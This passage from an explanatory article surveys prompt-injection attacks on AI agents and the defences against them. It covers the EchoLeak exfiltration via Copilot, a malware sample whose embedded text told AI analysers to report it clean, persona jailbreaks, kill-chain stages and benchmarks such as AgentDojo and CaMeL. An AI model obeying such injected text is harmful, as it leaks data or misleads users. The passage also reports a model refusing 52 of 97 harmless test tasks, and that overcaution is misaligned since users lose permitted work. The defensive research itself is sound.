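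Better training can't solve this if the filter sees only the wording of the request. Let *T* be the share of attackers' requests that it flags and *F* the share of employees' requests that it flags. Then

T − F ≤ D

where *D* is the share of the two sets of requests that does not overlap. If they overlap by 90%, *D* is 0.1, and a filter that flags 1% of employees' requests can catch at most 11% of the attackers'. If both groups use identical wording, it flags the same share of each. To do better, the filter needs other information, such as where the request came from or where the data will go.

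Ravia points to one clear warning sign that distinguished the EchoLeak email from an employee's request. The email came from outside the company but told the model to use information from beyond the email itself. Aim calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted input makes a model draw on trusted data without the user's consent. A filter given the source of each passage could look for such violations.

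Such a filter would still make mistakes. A client may email to ask what last year's contract said, and the employee may want Copilot's help with the reply. This is acceptable because the employee consents, but the filter can't confirm that from the client's email.

Making the injection classifier stricter would also block ordinary messages, because work email often contains instructions. Reddy and Gujral recommend strictly separating outside text from internal documents, but acknowledge that restricting outside messages makes Copilot less useful.

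### Alignment bypass and capability abuse

McHugh (2026) observes in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* that writers use "privilege escalation" to mean both overcoming a refusal (alignment bypass) and redirecting permissions the model already has (capability abuse).

An attack needs an alignment bypass only if the model would refuse a plain request for the payload from its authorised user. Persona prompts like DAN attempt this bypass on chatbots that would refuse a plain request for help with fraud. Copilot would normally help an employee find confidential information in the employee's own files, so the EchoLeak email had no refusal to overcome. Its mechanism only had to make Copilot treat an outsider's text as part of the employee's task.

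Security specialists call a system in this position a confused deputy, meaning one that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of the wrong person. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre similarly advises developers in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* to treat a language model as "inherently confusable", particularly when its output controls other software.

The distinction affects which defences can work. Training like HARC's, which strengthens refusal of harmful requests, would probably do little against EchoLeak because looking up a document is not a harmful request. Restricting Copilot's access to files would limit EchoLeak but would not stop a persona prompt from producing a scam letter in the chat window. Defending against some attacks requires both approaches. If a planted email makes an assistant write a threatening letter and send it from the victim's account, the writing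 may require an alignment bypass, while the sending is capability abuse.

### Seven components

McHugh, who works at the AI security company Preamble, proposes recording every prompt injection under seven headings. Five describe the attacker's text. The other two are the delivery vector, which is how the text enters the system, and the return channel, which is how the results get back to the attacker. The table compares McHugh's entries for EchoLeak with those for a bare persona prompt.

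| Component | What it does | EchoLeak | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | Provides harmless-looking content around the instructions | An email | None needed |
| Delivery vector | Brings the text to the model | Indirect, through email that Copilot retrieves | Direct, through the chat |
| Concealment | Hides or transforms the text | No separate entry | None |
| Context-break | Ends the trusted task so that new text reads as instructions | Structural separators | Optional |
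| Privilege escalation | Gets past a refusal or misuses existing permissions | Capability abuse | Alignment bypass |
| Payload | States the objective | Extract secrets | Produce harmful content |
| Return channel | Carries the result to the attacker | A web request through an approved Microsoft service | The chat window |

McHugh records persistence separately. The EchoLeak email stays in the mailbox, where the assistant can retrieve it again when answering later questions, whereas a persona prompt typed into a chat normally affects only that conversation.

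It isn't always clear which field a feature of an attack belongs in. The email's ordinary business wording could count as part of the carrier, since it looked legitimate, or as concealment, since it helped the email get past a classifier. Damianakis and Psounis instead classify the wording as a change to the instruction itself combined with a false reason to comply. McHugh gives rules to reduce such disagreements but reports no test of whether different analysts fill in the fields the same way.

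More usefully, the model separates a payload into three layers. The intent is what the attacker wants, the realisation is the wording that conveys it, and the compiled effect is what the software does. "Show current customer info" and "pull the active account record" are different realisations of the same intent, and may lead to the same database query. In EchoLeak, the injection classifier targeted the wording, while the link filter and the browser rule targeted the effect. However an attacker rewords the email, the data has to leave through some channel, and a company can list and close those channels.

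### Malware that asked for a clean verdict

Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an attack with an even more innocent payload. In early June 2025, an anonymous user uploaded a malicious program to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files. The program, which its author apparently named Skynet, contained text meant to make any AI model analysing it abandon its instructions and report that it had found no malware.

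The attempt failed when Check Point tested it on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, both of which continued the analysis. The program looked half-finished, and Check Point could only guess why its author had included the text.

A report of "no malware" is a normal and usually welcome answer. It does harm only when it is false, and a content filter can't tell whether it is without analysing the program itself. Closing outgoing channels wouldn't help either, because the attacker doesn't need to receive anything, and the return channel in McHugh's record is empty.

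McHugh labels the sample a weak attempt at alignment bypass, using a definition that includes overriding an application's instructions. The label doesn't fit the narrower definition, which covers only bypassing safety training, because a malware analyst has to be able to declare a file safe and no sensible safety training would prevent that.

### The promptware kill chain

A kill chain is a security term for the steps of an attack, each of which gives the defender a chance to stop it. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, apply the idea to "promptware", their word for prompts that work like malware. They list seven stages:

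1. **Initial access:** injected text enters the model's prompt.
2. **Privilege escalation:** a jailbreak overcomes the model's restrictions.
3. **Reconnaissance:** the injected text makes the model find out what data and tools it can reach.
4. **Persistence:** the instructions survive for later use, for example in a mailbox or the model's long-term memory.
5. **Command and control:** the attacker sends the compromised system new instructions.
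6. **Lateral movement:** the attack spreads to other programs or users.
7. **Actions on objective:** the attack achieves its purpose, such as stealing data or money.

Attackers can skip or combine stages. Brodt and colleagues note that an attacker who has injected text into the prompt may not need to jailbreak the model to do harm if the model would normally perform the requested action.

Brodt and colleagues applied the framework to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. By the count in their summary table, 22 reached at least four stages, and none reached more than five. The share reaching at least four rose from none of three in 2023 to seven of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 after that. Fewer defences address the later stages. They found many against injection and jailbreaking, but only three against lateral movement and none against reconnaissance.

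The stage counts depend on some debatable classifications. EchoLeak's four listed stages are initial access, privilege escalation, persistence and data theft. "Privilege escalation" here refers to Copilot automatically mixing retrieved text into its prompt. This is how the email entered the prompt, and it did not involve overcoming a refusal. Without that entry, EchoLeak has three stages. The upward trend may also partly reflect which attacks researchers chose to study and publish.

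### What two parts leave out

Dividing a prompt into attack mechanism and payload omits the route by which data leaves the system. In EchoLeak, that route was the best place to stop the attack. If the link filter had recognised every outside link and image, Copilot could have followed all of the email's instructions without any data leaving that way. If the browser rule alone had been complete, data could have left that way only if the employee clicked a link. The email specified the destination, so the destination was part of the payload, but whether the data reached it depended on software outside the prompt.

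How an injection is delivered also matters. Damianakis and Psounis examined 13 incidents disclosed between 2024 and 2026 and found that none needed more than three of their six ways of constructing an injection. In many cases the decisive technique was in the delivery, including how software displayed the text, so an analyst who looked only at the wording would have missed why the attack worked.

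The two-part division still explains how the attack could be reused, since someone with a working EchoLeak email could have kept its mechanism and asked for a different secret. McHugh recommends that security teams test the same way, changing one component while keeping the others fixed.

Two labels are also easier to apply than seven. For a persona prompt, most of McHugh's extra fields are empty or obvious. McHugh presents the model as descriptive and leaves how its components relate to attack success for later work. The model is most useful for agents and other applications that read outside data, where the extra fields show where to put a defence.

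For those applications, the term "harmful payload" can mislead, because the same words may be harmless from an employee and harmful from an outsider. Developers can avoid having to tell the two apart from the text by following the NCSC's advice to assume that an injection could do whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the system's tools. For Copilot, that would include reading anything the employee can open, so the safest limits are those that hold even after the model has accepted the attacker's instructions, as in designs such as CaMeL.

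## CaMeL and AgentDojo: limiting what an injected agent can do

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, restricts which actions an agent can take and where data can go, even if the model follows malicious instructions in an email or document. Most other defences against prompt injection target the attack mechanism, by trying to stop the model from following such instructions at all. Researchers often compare the two approaches on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks.

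### Defences that target the mechanism

Developers have several ways to make a model less likely to obey an outsider's text:

- **Marking untrusted text.** The application puts delimiters around outside text, or encodes it, so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request. Microsoft's Spotlighting works this way.
- **Ranking instructions by source.** OpenAI's instruction hierarchy trains a model to put the developer's instructions above the user's, and to give web pages and tool results no authority at all. SecAlign trains a model on preferred and rejected answers so that it ignores instructions that arrive in data.
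- **Detecting injections.** A classifier such as Prompt Guard 2 screens outside text before the model reads it.

These methods are easy to add to an existing agent. But they generally depend on what a model has learned, so they can't guarantee security (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*). For example, Damianakis and Psounis note that text formatted to look as if it came from a trusted source can defeat the ranking a model learns from the instruction hierarchy.

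### How AgentDojo tests an agent

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four simulated environments, each with its own user tasks and attacker goals. They paired every task with every goal in the same environment:

| Environment | User tasks | Attacker goals | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
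| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

A later version has 14 attacker goals in the workspace, which brings the total to 949 pairs.

One of AgentDojo's banking tests pairs a user's request to pay a bill with an attacker's goal of sending money to another account. The attacker's text appears somewhere an outsider could plausibly write, such as the bill itself. The attack mechanism comes from a template and the payload is the attacker's goal, so testers can change one and keep the other.

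An attack's success depends heavily on its template. Debenedetti and colleagues tried four templates on GPT-4o, and the most successful one presented the attack as an important message from the user. Its success rate fell from 45.8% to 23.7% when the message addressed GPT-4o by another model's name.

After each run, ordinary code checks what changed in the environment, such as whether the money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection might fool the judge too. They report the share of attacks that succeed, the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack, and the share it completes under attack with no malicious side effects.

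AgentDojo also tested a simple limit on actions. Before reading any outside data, the agent chose the tools it needed and lost access to the rest, so an agent asked to summarise emails could not send one. This cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. The limit can't help when the user's task needs the same tools as the attack, which was true of 17% of the test cases, or when the agent can't tell which tools it needs until it has read something.

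### One task through CaMeL

Suppose an editor at a publisher of detective novels asks an AI agent to summarise the notes from a cover meeting and email the summary to Marta in production. Someone at a gossip site has added a line to the notes telling the agent to email the site the book's final chapter. An ordinary agent reads this line before deciding what to do next, so it may send the chapter as well as the summary.

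CaMeL divides the work between two models and an interpreter, which is a program that runs code. The design builds on a 2023 proposal by Willison. As Peters-Gill and colleagues describe it, the process would go like this:

1. **Plan.** The planning model sees the editor's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program:

   ```
   notes = read_file("cover meeting notes")
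   summary = ask_reader("Summarise this", notes)
   send_email(to="Marta", body=summary)
   ```

2. **Fetch.** The interpreter runs the first line and stores the notes, including the injected instruction, under the name `notes`. It records where they came from and who may read them. The planning model never sees the contents.
3. **Read.** A second model, called the quarantined model, summarises the notes. It may follow the injected instruction, but it has no tools, so it can only return text.
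4. **Track.** The interpreter records that the summary depends on the notes.
5. **Check.** Before sending the email, the interpreter applies the company's security policy. The editor named Marta, and Marta may read the notes, so the policy allows it.
6. **Act.** Marta gets the summary. The gossip site gets nothing, because no line of the program sends the chapter anywhere.

The fixed program prevents an attacker from adding actions, and the policy prevents misuse of the planned ones. If the editor had asked the assistant to send the summary to everyone listed in the notes, the attacker could have added an address to the list. The program would then have emailed the summary to the attacker, unless a policy barred sending meeting notes outside the company.

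Neither protection has to recognise the attack, so it doesn't matter whether the injected line uses a persona, a cipher or a polite request. In EchoLeak, an outsider's email entered the same prompt that determined what Copilot did next. CaMeL keeps such untrusted text out of the prompt that determines the system's actions.

An attacker can still influence choices that the program already contains. Suppose the editor asks the agent to tell the printer to start if the notes show the cover is approved. A false line in the notes could then start the print run. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, and CaMeL's guarantee does not cover it because the editor's request included that action.

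### Attacks stopped, tasks completed and cost

Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom helped create CaMeL, tested it in October 2026 on a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents. They used no security policies, so the results measure the effect of the fixed program alone.

| Model | Attack success, without → with CaMeL | Tasks completed when not attacked, without → with CaMeL |
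|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 86.6% → 73.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% → 0.0% | 69.1% → 53.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% → 0.5% | 78.4% → 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% → 0.4% | 76.3% → 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% → 0.0% | 27.8% → 13.4% |

Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because the test environment looked like an attack. On the other 45, CaMeL reduced the model's completion rate only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

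The few attacks that got past CaMeL all relied on one agent copying outside text into its instructions to another agent, whose planning model then treated the text as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues stopped these attacks by passing outside text through a separate channel that the second planning model can't read. The change reduced GPT-4.1's completion rate further, to 24.7%.

Smaller models often fail to write the programs CaMeL needs. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran CaMeL on 15 open models, 13 of them with 12 billion parameters or fewer. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded (0.14%, compared with 16.7% without a defence), but the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 59.4% to 24.9%. On eight of the models, more than 15% of runs ended without a working program. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar result on the original 629 pairs, where CaMeL stopped every attack but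 completed only 29 of the 97 tasks.

CaMeL also uses more tokens and takes longer than an undefended agent. In Xu and colleagues' test, it used 93,700 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for the undefended agent, partly because the models had to repair broken programs. *AttriGuard* (2026) found that CaMeL took an average of 165 seconds per task with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 105 seconds with Llama 3.3 70B, roughly ten times as long as without a defence.

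CaMeL's overhead can be even higher for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), CaMeL raised output on 17 tasks from about 13,000 tokens to 456,000, because the planning model had to write long plans covering everything the agent might encounter. Part of the increase may be because the defended agent had five attempts at each task.

### When the attacker can revise the text

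GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the table above without CaMeL, but this result reflects the attacks as much as the model, since AgentDojo's standard attack uses fixed wording from 2024. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating the zero success rate as evidence of general robustness, because participants in a large public competition found successful injections against every frontier model tested.

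Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, replaced the fixed wording with an automated attacker. A language model rewrites each injection over six rounds, learning only how often earlier versions succeeded. It isn't told which defence it faces. On GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rates were:

| Defence | Fixed attack | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
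| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard, DataFilter and ProtectAI look for injected text. DRIFT restricts the agent's actions, but it also uses a language model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task, so an attacker can try to manipulate that model's judgment.

Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of the ten defences overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. PIGuard and ProtectAI, which target the attack mechanism, also reduced the share of tasks completed, by a quarter to a half on every model, because they removed harmless content that the agent needed.

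AutoDojo succeeded most often when the user left the action to outside content, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. With PIGuard in place, its success rate was 54.2% on these requests, compared with 17.3% when the user spelled out the whole task. The agent is supposed to follow the instructions on such a list, so an injected item doesn't have to look unusual.

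### What the benchmarks leave out

PIAtlas, an October 2026 taxonomy by Damianakis and Psounis, shows how narrow the standard attacks are. It labels 4,663 templates from 13 benchmarks by the six parts of an injection that an attacker can vary. It also labels 4,000 templates from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and could revise their attempts against its live defences. Those defences included classifiers, Spotlighting and a language model acting as judge.

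| What the template manipulates | AgentDojo | All 13 benchmarks | LLMail-Inject |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction itself | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Its apparent source | 94% | 35% | 76% |
| How legible it is (obfuscation) | 8% | 5% | 69% |
| The reason to comply | 89% | 29% | 67% |
| The situation or role | 0% | 14% | 4% |
| The form of the response | 0% | 8% | 12% |

AgentDojo covers four of the six classes, and the other common agent benchmarks cover between two and four. None of them includes a template that changes the situation or the model's role, so a good score on them is weak evidence of resistance to personas.

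The gap in obfuscation may matter more, because it is where attackers facing live defences differed most from the benchmarks. The category includes encoding, translation and rewording. Suppose a detector catches 95% of plain injections and 40% of obfuscated ones. If a fraction *q* of attacks are obfuscated, then

share caught = 0.95(1 − *q*) + 0.40*q* = 0.95 − 0.55*q*

Using invented detection rates for illustration, a detector might catch 92% of attacks when 5% of them are disguised, as in the benchmarks, but only 57% when 69% are disguised, as in LLMail-Inject. Any defence that handles plain text better than disguised text will score higher on the benchmarks than it would against attackers like those in LLMail-Inject. This also applies to marking and training, since a model may have learned to ignore only the kinds of injection it saw in training.

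However, the 69% includes attempts whether or not they worked. Only about 2% of the distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject and one other competition achieved their goal. The 69% also comes from a single email application, and attackers elsewhere may behave differently.

The mix of templates should matter much less to CaMeL's fixed program, because the planning model never reads them. The mix can still affect the quarantined model, and therefore the accuracy of a summary.

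### Lost tasks and the burden of writing policies

Most of CaMeL's failures in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests happened because the planning model had to write the program before seeing any data. If the editor asks the assistant to deal with whatever the printer's latest email requests, the planning model can't know which tools it will need, so the editor doesn't get help despite having done nothing suspicious.

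Peters-Gill and colleagues reply that CaMeL hurts stronger models less. Task completion fell by about 13 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and about 40 for GPT-4.1. Xu and colleagues found no significant link between a model's ability and how often its programs failed to run, but most of the models they tested were small. Better planning should recover some of the lost tasks, though not those that require the planner to respond to an email it hasn't read.

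Someone also has to write the policies, and Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, argue that an organisation with hundreds of tools would end up with inconsistent and duplicated rules. They suggest light checks for reading data, a quick confirmation for changes within the user's own files, and full checks with extra approval for sending data out or doing anything irreversible. This tiered approach seems sensible, but they report no test of it on CaMeL.

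Having the agent's own model write the policy works poorly, at least for small models. Xu and colleagues tested this with Progent, which checks each action against a policy the model generates. Progent let through 676 of 13,935 attacks and reduced the share of harmless tasks completed from 59.4% to 43.8%.

Their own system, CapLite, derives its policy from the tools' descriptions by fixed rules. Before the model reads outside data, it must list every action it will take that changes something, and each recipient, amount or destination must appear in the user's request. Otherwise the system asks the user to confirm. No attack succeeded, and CapLite used 17,100 tokens per task, fewer than the undefended agent. It removes the work of writing policies but recovers little of the lost usefulness, completing only 28.1% of harmless tasks.

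### Attacks that only corrupt the text

An attacker may not need a forbidden action to do harm. Debenedetti and colleagues give the example of a hotel listing that makes a model always recommend that hotel. In the editor's case, the injected line could make the summary falsely state that the cover is approved. The agent would still email the summary to Marta, as the editor requested.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 108 attacks in which an outsider's data passes for trusted information, such as an email sender's name. The attacks give the model no new instructions, so a mechanism detector has little to find. Prompt Guard 2 caught none of them, though it caught 326 of 935 ordinary injections.

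Without an added defence, these attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time on an agent using GPT-5.2. CaMeL without policies reduced this to 25.0%, because the attacks could still cause the quarantined model to pass on false values. Adding policies at first reduced it only to 23.1%, because a bug made the interpreter lose the record of where some values came from.

CaMeL's strict mode, which also tracks outside data that affects the program's choices, stopped all 108. But the agent then completed only 36.5% of harmless tasks, compared with 86.5% without a defence. So limits on data flow can stop this kind of corruption if the tracking is correct and the policies are precise, but many users would not accept such a large drop in completed tasks.

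These limits do not prevent all corruption. Xu and colleagues excluded 20 AgentDojo pairs from their attack success rate because the attacker in those pairs wanted only to place a sentence in the agent's answer, which they say CapLite does not defend against. Choi and colleagues had to extend CaMeL's policies to cover the final answer. If a user asks for a summary of an untrustworthy document, a rule that keeps the document's text out of the answer would also prevent the summary.

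### Can anyone solve prompt injection?

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in a December 2025 post that prompt injection attacks "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*. In SQL injection, an attacker enters database commands where a program expects data. Developers can prevent it by sending the program's commands and the data to the database separately.

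CaMeL keeps an agent's plan separate from outside data, but its guarantee covers only the agent's actions and the movement of data. Damianakis and Psounis point out that even the strongest guarantees of this kind leave the model as likely as before to confuse instructions with data. They report that OpenAI has publicly said that developers can contain prompt injection but not, in practice, solve it.

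The NCSC advises organisations to treat injection as a lasting risk and manage it through how they design, build and operate their systems, since no product can remove it. According to The Record, this might mean using the models for fewer things. The publisher could reasonably accept CaMeL's restrictions for an assistant that sends contracts and unpublished chapters, but decide that they prevent too many tasks to be worthwhile for one that only searches the public catalogue.
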